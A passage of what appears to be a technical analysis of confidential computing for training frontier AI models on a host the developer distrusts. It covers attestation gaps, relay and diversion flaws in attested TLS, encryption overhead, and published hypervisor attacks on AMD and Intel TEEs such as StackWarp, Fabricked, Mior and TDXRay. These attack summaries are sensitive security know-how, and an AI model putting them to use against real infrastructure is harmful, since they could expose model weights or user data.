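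At this stage, a dishonest host could offer genuine machines with old firmware that has a known flaw. A strict policy would reject them. But the developer is paying for the cluster while it sits idle, and so has a reason to accept them.

### Releasing the key

According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key server sends the CVM a token if the evidence matches the reference values. A program in the CVM uses the token to request the key it needs. The CVM then decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory.

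The host can still refuse to run the CVM, shut it down or supply an out-of-date checkpoint. The developer also can't take back a key after sending it to an approved CVM, so somebody who breaks into the CVM later could steal it. The developer can limit the damage by repeating the attestation during the run and by encrypting each server's share of the checkpoint with a different key, so that a break-in at one server exposes only that server's share.

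### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report can't show that approved software is free of bugs, because the software's hash doesn't change when someone discovers one. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its design does not cover, along with the security of networks and storage outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The attestation report also can't show that the training data was sound or that the run followed the developer's plan.

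A correct program can still depend on something faulty that the report doesn't describe. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that were not random enough while signaling success. A CVM that generated its encryption keys from those numbers could still produce a valid report, because the signature doesn't cover how software generated a key.

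For a developer training abroad, the biggest gap is that the report doesn't show where the machine is. A server in a private workshop can produce a report as acceptable as one from the same model of server in a guarded data center. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against active tampering with the memory bus, so security depends partly on who has physical access to the machine, which the report doesn't show either.

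### Connections that end at the wrong machine

The developer and the CVM communicate over a network that the host controls. They can protect the connection with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Attested TLS adds attestation to TLS and is supposed to ensure that the encrypted connection ends inside the machine that produced the report. Two studies led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that several versions don't ensure this.

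*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes how an attacker can divert a connection from one confidential virtual machine (CVM) to another without the client noticing. This is possible when the two CVMs run identical software on different machines, because their measurements match. A training cluster has thousands of identical CVMs by design. Diversion within the leased hall would do little harm, but diversion to a machine in a laboratory might do more.

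In a relay attack, a client accepts a report from one machine while its connection ends at another. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied designs that send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. These designs put a value into the report to bind it to the connection. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, to test seven choices of this value, including random numbers from the client, the server's public key and combinations of several values. None of the seven securely bound the report to the keys that later encrypt the data.

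The vulnerability record CVE-2026-33697 is narrower. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, on both AMD and Intel processors, and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10, according to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026). An attacker must first obtain the temporary private key that the CVM uses for the connection, which takes physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, such as a side-channel attack, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports the same weakness in Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, and in the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

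Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right. The relay finding matters less to a developer who suspects the host than to an ordinary customer, because a host that could extract a connection key from a CVM might well be able to extract the checkpoint key from the same memory. Diversion is more troubling for this developer because it doesn't depend on a leaked connection key.

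Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when both sides share secret keys they can bind it to. Privasys, another affected company, switched to this method in September 2026, and Cocos AI has published a plan to do so. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed another relay vulnerability in Edgeless's product.

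The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has not chosen between the methods. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. But in late September, the responsible working group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, according to its page, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Proposals for attestation during and after the handshake were both still being revised by their authors. Sardar co-wrote the proposal for attestation after the handshake and so has a stake in the choice, although the team has published its models and other IETF participants have reproduced the results.

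### Tying a report to a building

Diversion would matter much less if the developer accepted reports only from machines it knew were in the leased hall. Every recent server CPU with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its report or certificates. In Sakurai's scheme, the organization that manages a group of machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the developer checks that the report and the certificate match. This adds about 5 milliseconds. A report from a chip without such a certificate fails the check, even if the attacker has stolen that chip's attestation key.

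Intel and AMD have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, but only those with Intel chips. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key, so that each report shows which provider runs the machine.

Rezabek and colleagues propose data center execution assurance, which adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a server has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM as its own. In a rented confidential virtual machine (CVM), the provider runs a virtual TPM, and both the virtual TPM and the CPU measure the CVM's software. If the two sets of measurements differ, they don't describe the same CVM.

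On a bare-metal server, the scheme uses the physical TPM and doesn't trust the software beneath the CVM. The physical TPM releases a signing key for the virtual TPM only if the server started with the expected software, and the CVM includes a hash of the matching public key in its own report. The team built this on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved in a formal model that malicious host software can't fake the location, assuming nobody tampers with the hardware. Sakurai objects that the TPM opens new routes of attack and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. The new routes of attack are the more serious problem, because the delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts months.

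The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Its members may watch an installation in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each entry.

| Proposal | What connects the report to an owner or place | Whom the developer must also trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's provider key | A signing key reserved for one cloud provider | The provider |
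| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner's certificate for an Intel CPU | The owner |
| TEE Anchor | An organization's certificate for an Intel, AMD or Arm CPU | That organization |
| Data center execution assurance | A TPM that the provider has certified | The provider and the TPM's maker |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | An entry in a shared registry | A majority of the members |

Four of the five proposals usually rely on the company that runs the building. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument works well for a bank's customer who wants to know that the bank's software runs at Google. It is much weaker if the developer suspects the host, or a government that could give the host orders, because the suspect would then be certifying its own machines.

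The developer could sign the certificates itself. Its staff would attend the installation, record each CPU's identifier and accept only those CPUs. They could do the same with the GPUs' identity keys. But these certificates don't show where a chip is. If somebody later moves the server to a workshop, its reports will still pass the developer's checks until the developer learns of the move and revokes the certificate.

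## What the protection costs a training run

A machine goes through attestation mainly when it starts, so the checks add little time to a run that lasts for months, but encryption takes time at every training step. The added time depends on how often data leaves a chip and hardly at all on how much arithmetic the chips do.

### Where the time goes

An NVIDIA GPU computes on unencrypted data even in confidential mode, so encrypting and checking data adds work only when the data leaves the chip's package.

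Tests on single GPUs support this. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested Hopper chips serving language models and found little overhead inside the GPU. Most of the loss came from transfers between the CPU and the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a much harder case, in which one H100 repeatedly swapped whole models in and out of its memory. The server's throughput was 45–70% higher without protection.

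Training sends little data over the link between the CPU and the GPU. A batch of 4 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, takes up 16 megabytes at 4 bytes per token. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes (GB) a second for large encrypted transfers, so the batch would cross in under 2 milliseconds. The CPU also sends the GPU a stream of commands. Each took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 16 with it, or 31 when eight GPUs shared one confidential virtual machine (CVM). Even 5,000 commands at 31 microseconds each would take only 0.16 seconds, around 1% of a 14-second training step.

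The GPUs exchange far more data with one another. In data parallelism, the simplest way to share the work, every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The GPUs then add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. They usually do this in a ring. Each GPU cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs and passes pieces to its neighbor, which adds its own gradients and passes the sums on. A second trip around the ring gives every GPU the totals.

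With n GPUs, the two trips take 2(n − 1) rounds. If the links are encrypted, each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another in every round. For k such exchanges per training step, each GPU therefore performs

4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations. The number grows with the number of GPUs, and also with the size of the model, because training software splits a larger model's gradients into more exchanges.

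Large models also use tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic of each layer among several GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their results before starting the next layer, so it is harder to overlap the communication with other work.

### Why one study found 41.6 times and another 13%

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without protection for six image and language models. On four GPUs, a protected step took 8.68 times as long on average as an unprotected one. For GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, it took 41.6 times as long.

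The team used PyTorch, a common training library, which sends gradients in many small portions so that the GPUs can exchange one portion while they compute the next. Without protection, communication took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's step time. With protection, the 142 exchanges in each step required 1,704 cryptographic operations on each of the four GPUs. Lee and colleagues then made the portions about ten times larger, which reduced the number of exchanges to nine. Each exchange added 1.6 times as much overhead as before, but the total overhead fell by 90%. GPT-2-XL still ran 3.03 times slower than without protection.

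Asad and Grunseid trained larger models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, running each job with the protection on and then off, from the same disks. The protection increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds (13%) for a model with 41 billion weights, and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds (11%) for a model with about 43 billion. The second model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

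Most of the gap between the two studies comes from the encryption. NVIDIA had not released drivers that encrypted traffic between GPUs when Lee and colleagues did their work, so they wrote their own code to emulate that encryption and ran it on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. For the language models, the emulation differed from a real H100 in confidential mode by only 1.3% on average. However, that comparison used a single GPU, so it could not check the encryption of gradients exchanged between GPUs, which has the largest effect on the results.

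The 41.6-fold slowdown applies to a system that NVIDIA has never sold. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt it at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

The workloads differed too. In the GPT-2-XL run, each GPU processed one text example per step because it had no memory left for more. The arithmetic took less than a second, but the gradients came to as much as 6 GB, regardless of batch size. Asad and Grunseid's larger step spread the overhead over about 14 seconds.

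Lee and colleagues also tried sharded training, in which each GPU stores part of the model and fetches the rest as needed. The protection added only 21% to GPT-2-XL's training time on two GPUs, even with the slow emulated encryption, because each step needed five exchanges instead of 142. This is probably their most useful figure for a frontier developer, because frontier models are far too large for every GPU to store a full copy.

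### A third set of measurements

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) tested eight-GPU servers of both generations. They work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the performance loss.

The tests involved fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on new data. Throughput fell by 21% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) on B300 GPUs and by 18% for Gemma 4 (31 billion) on H200s. A 21% loss makes a job take 27% longer. The losses rose to about 30% and 32% with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less arithmetic per step but nearly as many commands and exchanges, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

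The two 2026 studies disagree about what causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs and call it a hardware floor. But the H200 server lost 18% of its performance even though its Hopper GPUs do not encrypt that traffic. Verma and Drean found that small exchanges took roughly 10 to 15 microseconds longer on both GPU generations, and they suspect setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

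On Blackwell, confidential mode also stops the switches from adding up the GPUs' results as they pass through. The switches aren't allowed access to unencrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves. Verma and Drean expect this slowdown to be harder to remove than the one from slow commands. If firmware causes much of the remaining slowdown, NVIDIA may be able to reduce it without new chips.

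Software also explains some of the variation. Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-weight model took 24% longer under protection when they used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. They reason that 8-bit numbers speed up the arithmetic but not the communication, so communication takes up a larger share of each step. That makes sense in general, but in their test the 8-bit step was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95. A developer with well-tuned 8-bit training could see quite a different penalty.

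NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but none of the results above supports applying that figure to training. Its benchmarks cover only serving, and even there throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load.

### A 90-day run

Suppose that a training run would take 90 days without protection, and that each step slows down as it did for the 41-billion-weight model:

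90 × 15.8 / 13.95 ≈ 102 days

The protection would delay the model by about 12 days. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX for its Colossus clusters, 12 more days would cost about half a billion dollars. The developer could instead add GPUs to finish on time. A cluster of 72,000 GPUs would need about 9,500 more, if each added GPU did as much work as the original ones.

| Measurement | Hardware | Step time, relative to no protection | A 90-day run would take |
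| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid, 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200 | 1.11 | 100 days |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41B, 16-bit | 8 B200 | 1.13 | 102 days |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200 | 1.22 | 110 days |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41B, 8-bit | 8 B200 | 1.24 | 112 days |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300 | 1.27 | 114 days |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, tuned | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | 3.03 | 273 days |
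| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | 41.6 | about 10 years |

The five measurements on real confidential hardware give a delay of 10 to 24 days. A frontier developer's software would be more carefully tuned than a standard fine-tuning recipe, so the lower end seems more likely for work within a single server.

Some delays are not included in the step time. To save a checkpoint, each GPU sends its share of the training state over the encrypted link to the CPU. Sending 100 GB takes about 10 seconds, compared with 2 on an unprotected link, but the difference hardly matters if checkpoints are saved once an hour. Restarts after hardware failures may matter more, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start and attest a CVM.

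Hopper's multi-GPU mode also can't replace its encryption keys during a run. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that the program will crash when the link to the CPU runs out of fresh starting values for encrypting its messages, and advises restarting the CVM before that happens.

NVIDIA also turns off performance counters, detailed GPU timers and profiling when the protection is on. Engineers need these tools to find which parts of the training code are slow, so they would probably have to do much of the tuning on unprotected machines.

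### From one server to thousands

All these measurements used at most eight GPUs, while a frontier run connects thousands of servers. Their network normally relies on GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA's *Chapter 43. GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes as a direct path between the GPU and another device. It lets a network card read and write GPU memory without first copying the data to the server's main memory.

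Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA lists the feature as incompatible, separately from features that a later release might enable, and Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that it was still blocked on Blackwell. The network card sits outside the TEE, so a host could use it to read the weights.

The data has to detour through the CPU. The GPU encrypts its gradients and sends them to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts them, encrypts them again for the network and passes them to the network card. The receiving server reverses these steps. Lee and colleagues expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time can encrypt for each GPU, so adding cores doesn't help.

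No one appears to have published a measurement of training across servers in confidential mode, but the added communication time can be roughly estimated. If many eight-GPU servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model, the gradients take up 82 GB at two bytes each, or about 10 GB per GPU. In a large ring, each GPU sends nearly twice its share, or about 20 GB, at every step. This takes 0.4 seconds at 50 GB a second, roughly the speed of the unprotected link between GPU and CPU, and 2 seconds at the encrypted link's 10 GB a second. Another of Asad and Grunseid's tests gave only 3.5 GB a second, and at that speed it would take almost 6 seconds.

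In a 14-second step, a 2-second gradient exchange could run during the arithmetic without adding time. But a developer with thousands of servers usually divides each batch among more of them to finish sooner. Each GPU then has less arithmetic to do, while the gradients stay the same size. Once the arithmetic takes only 2 seconds, adding servers shortens the step by almost nothing, because the exchange still takes 2 seconds.

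The overhead gets worse if the model doesn't fit in one server. A trillion-weight model has about 16 TB of training state, and the eight B200s in a server have less than 1.5 TB of usable memory between them. At least 11 servers would have to share one copy of the model, and they would need to exchange pieces of it during every step as well as gradients at the end. So for a frontier developer, the network between servers is a bigger obstacle than the 13% overhead measured inside one.

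### What TDISP and rack-scale systems would change

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that lets a CVM check a device, such as a GPU or a network card, and admit it to the protected area. An admitted device no longer needs a bounce buffer. If the GPU and the network card both supported TDISP, GPUDirect RDMA could work in confidential mode, and data would no longer have to pass through the CPU.

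With TDISP, the developer would also have to trust the network card's maker and firmware, and include every card in its attestation. TDISP protects data only as far as the card, so the card would have to encrypt the data again before sending it over the host's cables.

In June 2026 both Asad and Grunseid and Verma and Drean were still waiting for the support that Blackwell servers need to use TDISP.

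NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks make the protected group larger. The 72 GPUs in a rack have 20.7 TB of memory in total, according to the cloud company Lambda. The 16 TB training state of a trillion-weight model would fit, although the intermediate results of the computation also need space. The most frequent exchanges could then stay inside the rack, and mainly gradients would travel between racks.

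Traffic between racks still goes through network cards. Lambda advertises RDMA for these connections, but it is unclear whether RDMA works with confidential mode on. No one seems to have independently measured NVIDIA's multi-machine solution yet.

The racks are on the market, but a customer still has to find a cloud that offers the confidential mode. NVIDIA expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in one quarter as shipments began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. By mid-November 2026, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to NVIDIA's quarterly results as reported in TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. A list of companies adopting the confidential mode in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* includes CoreWeave,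 Azure, Nebius and SpaceXAI, but not Oracle.

### The largest known training inside TEEs

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a frontier model from scratch inside TEEs. The largest model known to have had any training inside one is probably Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. Tinfoil and Workshop Labs worked together on its post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text. They used servers with several Hopper GPUs, according to Verma and Drean. Workshop Labs is building a service on Tinfoil's system for customers who want to fine-tune large open models on sensitive data (Tinfoil, 2026).

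Post-training usually needs much less compute than the original training, and methods such as LoRA reduce it further. The largest model in any run with published timings is the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Verma and Drean fine-tuned on eight GPUs, whereas a 72,000-GPU cluster has 9,000 times as many.

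## Attacks by a host that controls the server's software

A developer accepts a slower run so that it doesn't have to trust the host's software. Since 2024, researchers have published several attacks in which a malicious hypervisor defeated this protection, mostly on AMD processors. None requires opening a server. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and sometimes of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. A dishonest host already controls both. A rogue employee or a hacker inside a cloud provider's systems could gain that control too, according to SecurityWeek, which considers such an attack unlikely in practice. The researchers worked on test machines, and there appears to be no public report of a real theft by any of these methods.

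### Control over a running program

Encrypting a program's memory does not guarantee that the program runs as written. Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research center for information security, demonstrated this in January 2026 with an attack called StackWarp.

A program uses an area of memory called the stack to record, among other things, where to continue after it finishes a subroutine. The processor keeps a pointer to the top of the stack. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) explains that malicious host software can briefly make this pointer wrong for a program inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) if the two share a processor core through hyperthreading. The program may then use a wrong value or continue in the wrong place. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt the CVM's memory.

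In the laboratory, the team reconstructed a private encryption key, logged in without a password, and ran its own code in the kernel, the core of the CVM's operating system. The last would be the worst for a training run, because the kernel can read everything in the CVM.

CISPA lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as affected, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the Zen 1 and Zen 2 server chips as unaffected. This is probably because AMD introduced SEV-SNP with Zen 3, so the older chips have no such protection to break. AMD rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 (low) on one version of the industry's severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on a newer one. It fixed the flaw with new microcode (the low-level instructions inside the CPU), which an operator can load while the server is running.

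Two attacks from 2024, together called Ahoi, also interfered with a running CVM. Researchers at ETH Zurich carried them out using interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task and handle another. The first, Heckler, gave them administrator access to CVMs on both AMD and Intel machines, according to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*. The second, WeSee, worked only on AMD machines and also exposed the keys of encrypted network connections. AMD and Intel blamed the Linux kernel, whose developers released patches. AMD added that its chips had features to prevent such attacks, but Linux did not yet support them.

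### The set-up of memory protection

When the server starts, the chip's security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of who owns each page of memory. If the table is wrong, the hardware enforces the wrong rules. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* described a short window during this setup in which a host could overwrite eight bytes and compromise the whole table. Researchers at ETH Zurich published three more attacks on the security processor's work in 2026.

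In the **Fabricked** attack (April), a malicious BIOS changed how the chip routes memory traffic, so the security processor's entries never reached the table. The chip still reported a successful start. The researchers could then read and change a CVM's memory and forge its attestation report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attack worked every time on Zen 5 server chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates its severity 5.9 and lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well.

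**Staleus (June).** This attack requires control of only the hypervisor. Processors keep recent data in caches, small fast memories on the chip, before writing it to main memory. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that a host could make the security processor ignore the CPU's caches and work with outdated data. After a CVM had passed attestation, they used this flaw to falsify the record of whether it allows debugging, a mode in which the host can read and change the CVM's memory. They confirmed the flaw on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 chip.

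AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives Staleus a severity score of 4.0 (medium) and says that an attacker would need precise timing. The researchers report that the attack always succeeded. Even if the timing were difficult, that would not much hinder a host that can retry as often as it likes.

**Mior (November).** The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a device such as a graphics card. *Mior* (2026) describes redirecting the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to the attacker's device, which left part of the protection uninitialized. The researchers turned on debugging in a CVM that prohibited it in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They also made a malicious CVM produce the attestation report of a harmless one. Both tests worked while ciphertext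 hiding, AMD's newer protection against reading encrypted memory, was on. The researchers tested one Zen 5 chip and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD's fix is an update to the security processor's firmware.

The forged reports in Fabricked and Mior are especially serious for a developer training abroad, because a developer that trusts one may send its checkpoint key to software that the host wrote.

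### Leaks from the processor's caches

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google also published in November 2026, reads leftover data from a cache without changing anything in the CVM. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, the processor leaves part of the CVM's saved state in that cache without the usual cleanup.

The attack in *SKYFALL* builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025 that leak data through the timing of instructions. AMD had released fixes, but *SKYFALL* describes gaps in them. With control of the hypervisor, the team recovered a disk encryption key and the contents of a CVM's registers, the small storage cells a processor calculates with. The team also extracted decrypted microcode updates and data from a protected memory area that the server's firmware uses.

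The researchers had modified the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, so the key theft is weaker evidence of what a real attacker could do. They say an attacker could use a known technique to reach the same moment without a modified kernel, but they did not demonstrate it for this key. AMD released new microcode in August.

Registers hold far too little data for anyone to copy a model through them at a useful speed, but a host that reads a decryption key from them could decrypt the checkpoints it already stores.

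### Inference from memory access patterns

A host can also learn something from where in memory a program reads and writes, even without seeing the data. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), from CISPA, the University of California San Diego and Google, showed this for Intel's TDX in *TDXRay*. They tested three recent generations of Intel Xeon server processors, and all three were affected. The attacker needs control of the host's kernel and hypervisor.

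In the most striking demonstration, the researchers reconstructed prompts sent to a language model. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or word fragment in a table and replaces it with a number. The lookup touches different parts of memory for different words, so the pattern of memory accesses can be used to work out the prompt. The attack worked on the tokenizers of two open models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Encrypting the GPU's traffic does not prevent this attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

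Training is less exposed to this leak. A developer can tokenize its data on its own machines and upload the tokens in encrypted form. Copying weights from disk to a GPU also accesses memory in much the same order whatever their values, so the access pattern should reveal little about them. The researchers also recovered an encryption key, but from a textbook implementation known to leak. Current server processors have built-in encryption instructions that avoid this problem.

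Intel has not issued a fix or a severity rating for TDXRay, because its threat model excludes such side channels. AMD takes the same position on its own chips, calling the techniques known and out of scope in its responses *TDXRay* (2026) and *SNPeek*, the second of which addresses a similar study of SEV-SNP. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a lookup table whose access pattern doesn't depend on the text, and found the extra time acceptable for Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They also propose that a CVM watch for the unusually frequent page faults and cache misses that their attack causes.

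### What the attacks mean for weights on a GPU

All these attacks target the CPU, and none reads the GPU's memory directly. No team appears to have demonstrated stealing weights from a GPU in confidential mode.

StackWarp, Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and the Ahoi attacks still threaten those weights, because the GPU's protection depends on the CVM and these attacks give the host access to the CVM or control over it.

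Skyfall threatens the weights mainly if it exposes a key. TDXRay has so far revealed text and encryption keys on the CPU, but nothing about the contents of a GPU.

A developer could therefore limit the damage by keeping as little as possible in the CVM. This works better for serving a finished model, which can load its weights once, than for training, where servers exchange gradients through their CVMs at every step.

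### Fixes that the host has to install

AMD usually had a fix ready before a flaw became public. The dates below are for server processors. "Platform firmware" is the package that server makers use to build their BIOS updates.

| Attack | Vendor informed | Fix released | Made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackWarp | By June 2025 | Microcode July 14, 2025; platform firmware June 30 to December 15, 2025 | January 15, 2026 |
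| Fabricked | August 2025 | Platform firmware November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | Platform firmware November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 |
| Mior | By August 2026 | Security processor firmware August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |
| Skyfall | By August 2026 | Microcode August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 |
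| TDXRay | November 2025 | None; outside Intel's threat model | By May 2026 |

After AMD releases new platform firmware, the server maker has to turn it into a BIOS update for each product, and the host has to install the update and restart the server. Sometimes the customer has to act too. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes flaws that required customers to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines.

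Old microcode can also stay in circulation because software distributors are slow to ship updates. Debian's *CVE-2025-29943*, the Linux distribution's page on StackWarp, lists the microcode package in two established releases as vulnerable. A newer branch has a fixed version, but it is dated September 2026, 14 months after AMD released the microcode. Large cloud companies probably don't wait for Debian, since they can get updates from AMD or their server makers.

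The severity ratings may add to the delay, since operators often use them to decide what to patch first. Attacks that require administrator privileges get lower scores, which makes sense for an ordinary server, whose administrator can already read everything. But confidential computing is supposed to protect against the administrator, so a low score is a poor guide to the risk a developer faces from its host. AMD also scored StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus as causing no loss of secrecy, although the researchers recovered a private key with StackWarp and gained the ability to read CVM memory with the other two.

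The developer depends on the host, the party it most suspects, to fix the StackWarp vulnerability. When CISPA published StackWarp, Zhang advised the machines' operators to install the updates and consider turning off hyperthreading for sensitive CVMs, according to idw's *StackWarp* (2026). A dishonest host would do neither unless somebody checked.

Attestation lets a developer check whether a server is patched. AMD's bulletins for StackWarp and Fabricked list the minimum version numbers that a patched machine should report, and a developer can withhold its checkpoint key from any server that reports a lower one. The SEV-SNP attestation report also shows whether hyperthreading is on. AMD derives the key that signs the report partly from the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to sign a report as if it had newer firmware.

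But the developer needs to know which numbers to ask for. AMD added them to the StackWarp bulletin on February 27, 2026, six weeks after publication. The Staleus bulletin lists none. The Staleus fix came in the same platform firmware as the Fabricked fix, so a developer has to infer that Staleus is fixed from the fix for Fabricked.

Checking versions also requires the developer to be willing to stop training. If AMD publishes a serious flaw in the middle of a run, the developer has to pause, wait for the host to update thousands of servers, attest them again and resume from a checkpoint. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, each idle hour costs about $1.7 million. A day's pause would still cost far less than the loss of a frontier model. The choice is harder if the host says it needs six weeks to test the new BIOS, and an honest host might well say this too.

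Requiring the latest firmware does not fully protect a developer. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024), a mathematical study of the system's software interface, found that a provider could make a platform's firmware look up to date when it was not. The latest firmware can also contain flaws that nobody has reported. The Zen 4 chip on which Schlüter and Shinde tested Staleus went on sale in November 2022, and AMD released the fix in December 2025. For three years, a developer that required the latest firmware would still have been exposed to anyone who had found the flaw.

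### A weak foundation or ordinary repair

The optimistic reading is that security engineering is working normally. University researchers look for flaws, report them privately and publish after the vendor has prepared a fix. More published attacks may mean that more people are looking. A CVM with an occasional flaw is still more secure than an ordinary virtual machine.

StackWarp and Ahoi fit this interpretation fairly well, because each had a specific cause that the vendor or the Linux developers could remove. Skyfall fits less well because it exploited gaps in an earlier fix.

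The attacks on SEV-SNP's set-up are harder to dismiss as isolated bugs. The ETH Zurich researchers group Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and BreakFAST into one family because all four corrupt the internal connections through which the security processor reaches memory. AMD (2026) listed another routing flaw in its May bulletin, with the same 5.9 rating as Fabricked. Mior does not depend on the flaw behind Fabricked, so repairing one did not remove the other.

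These attacks all work because the security processor, which is supposed to protect customers from the host, depends on connections that the host's BIOS and hypervisor help to configure. AMD can lock each dangerous setting as researchers find it, but more attacks of the same kind seem likely unless it removes the host from this part of the set-up or makes the security processor verify the result independently. There is also little sign that the attacks are becoming much harder, since Mior needs more than Staleus did but still nothing that a host lacks.

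A developer could choose servers with Intel processors instead, and Schlüter and Shinde say that Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX, which has no separate security processor of this kind at its root. But Heckler worked on TDX, and TDXRay has no hardware fix. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, some of which had no fix yet. They included critical vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX software.

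## Attacks that need physical access

Someone who opens a server can place an interposer between the processor and its memory. A vendor can often repair a firmware flaw, and a developer can check the firmware version before it sends a key, but neither step helps much against an interposer. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models and rely on the data center's operator to keep attackers away from the machines. A developer that distrusts its host can't rely on this protection, because the suspected attacker is the operator, whose technicians open servers every day.

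### Falling costs and growing results

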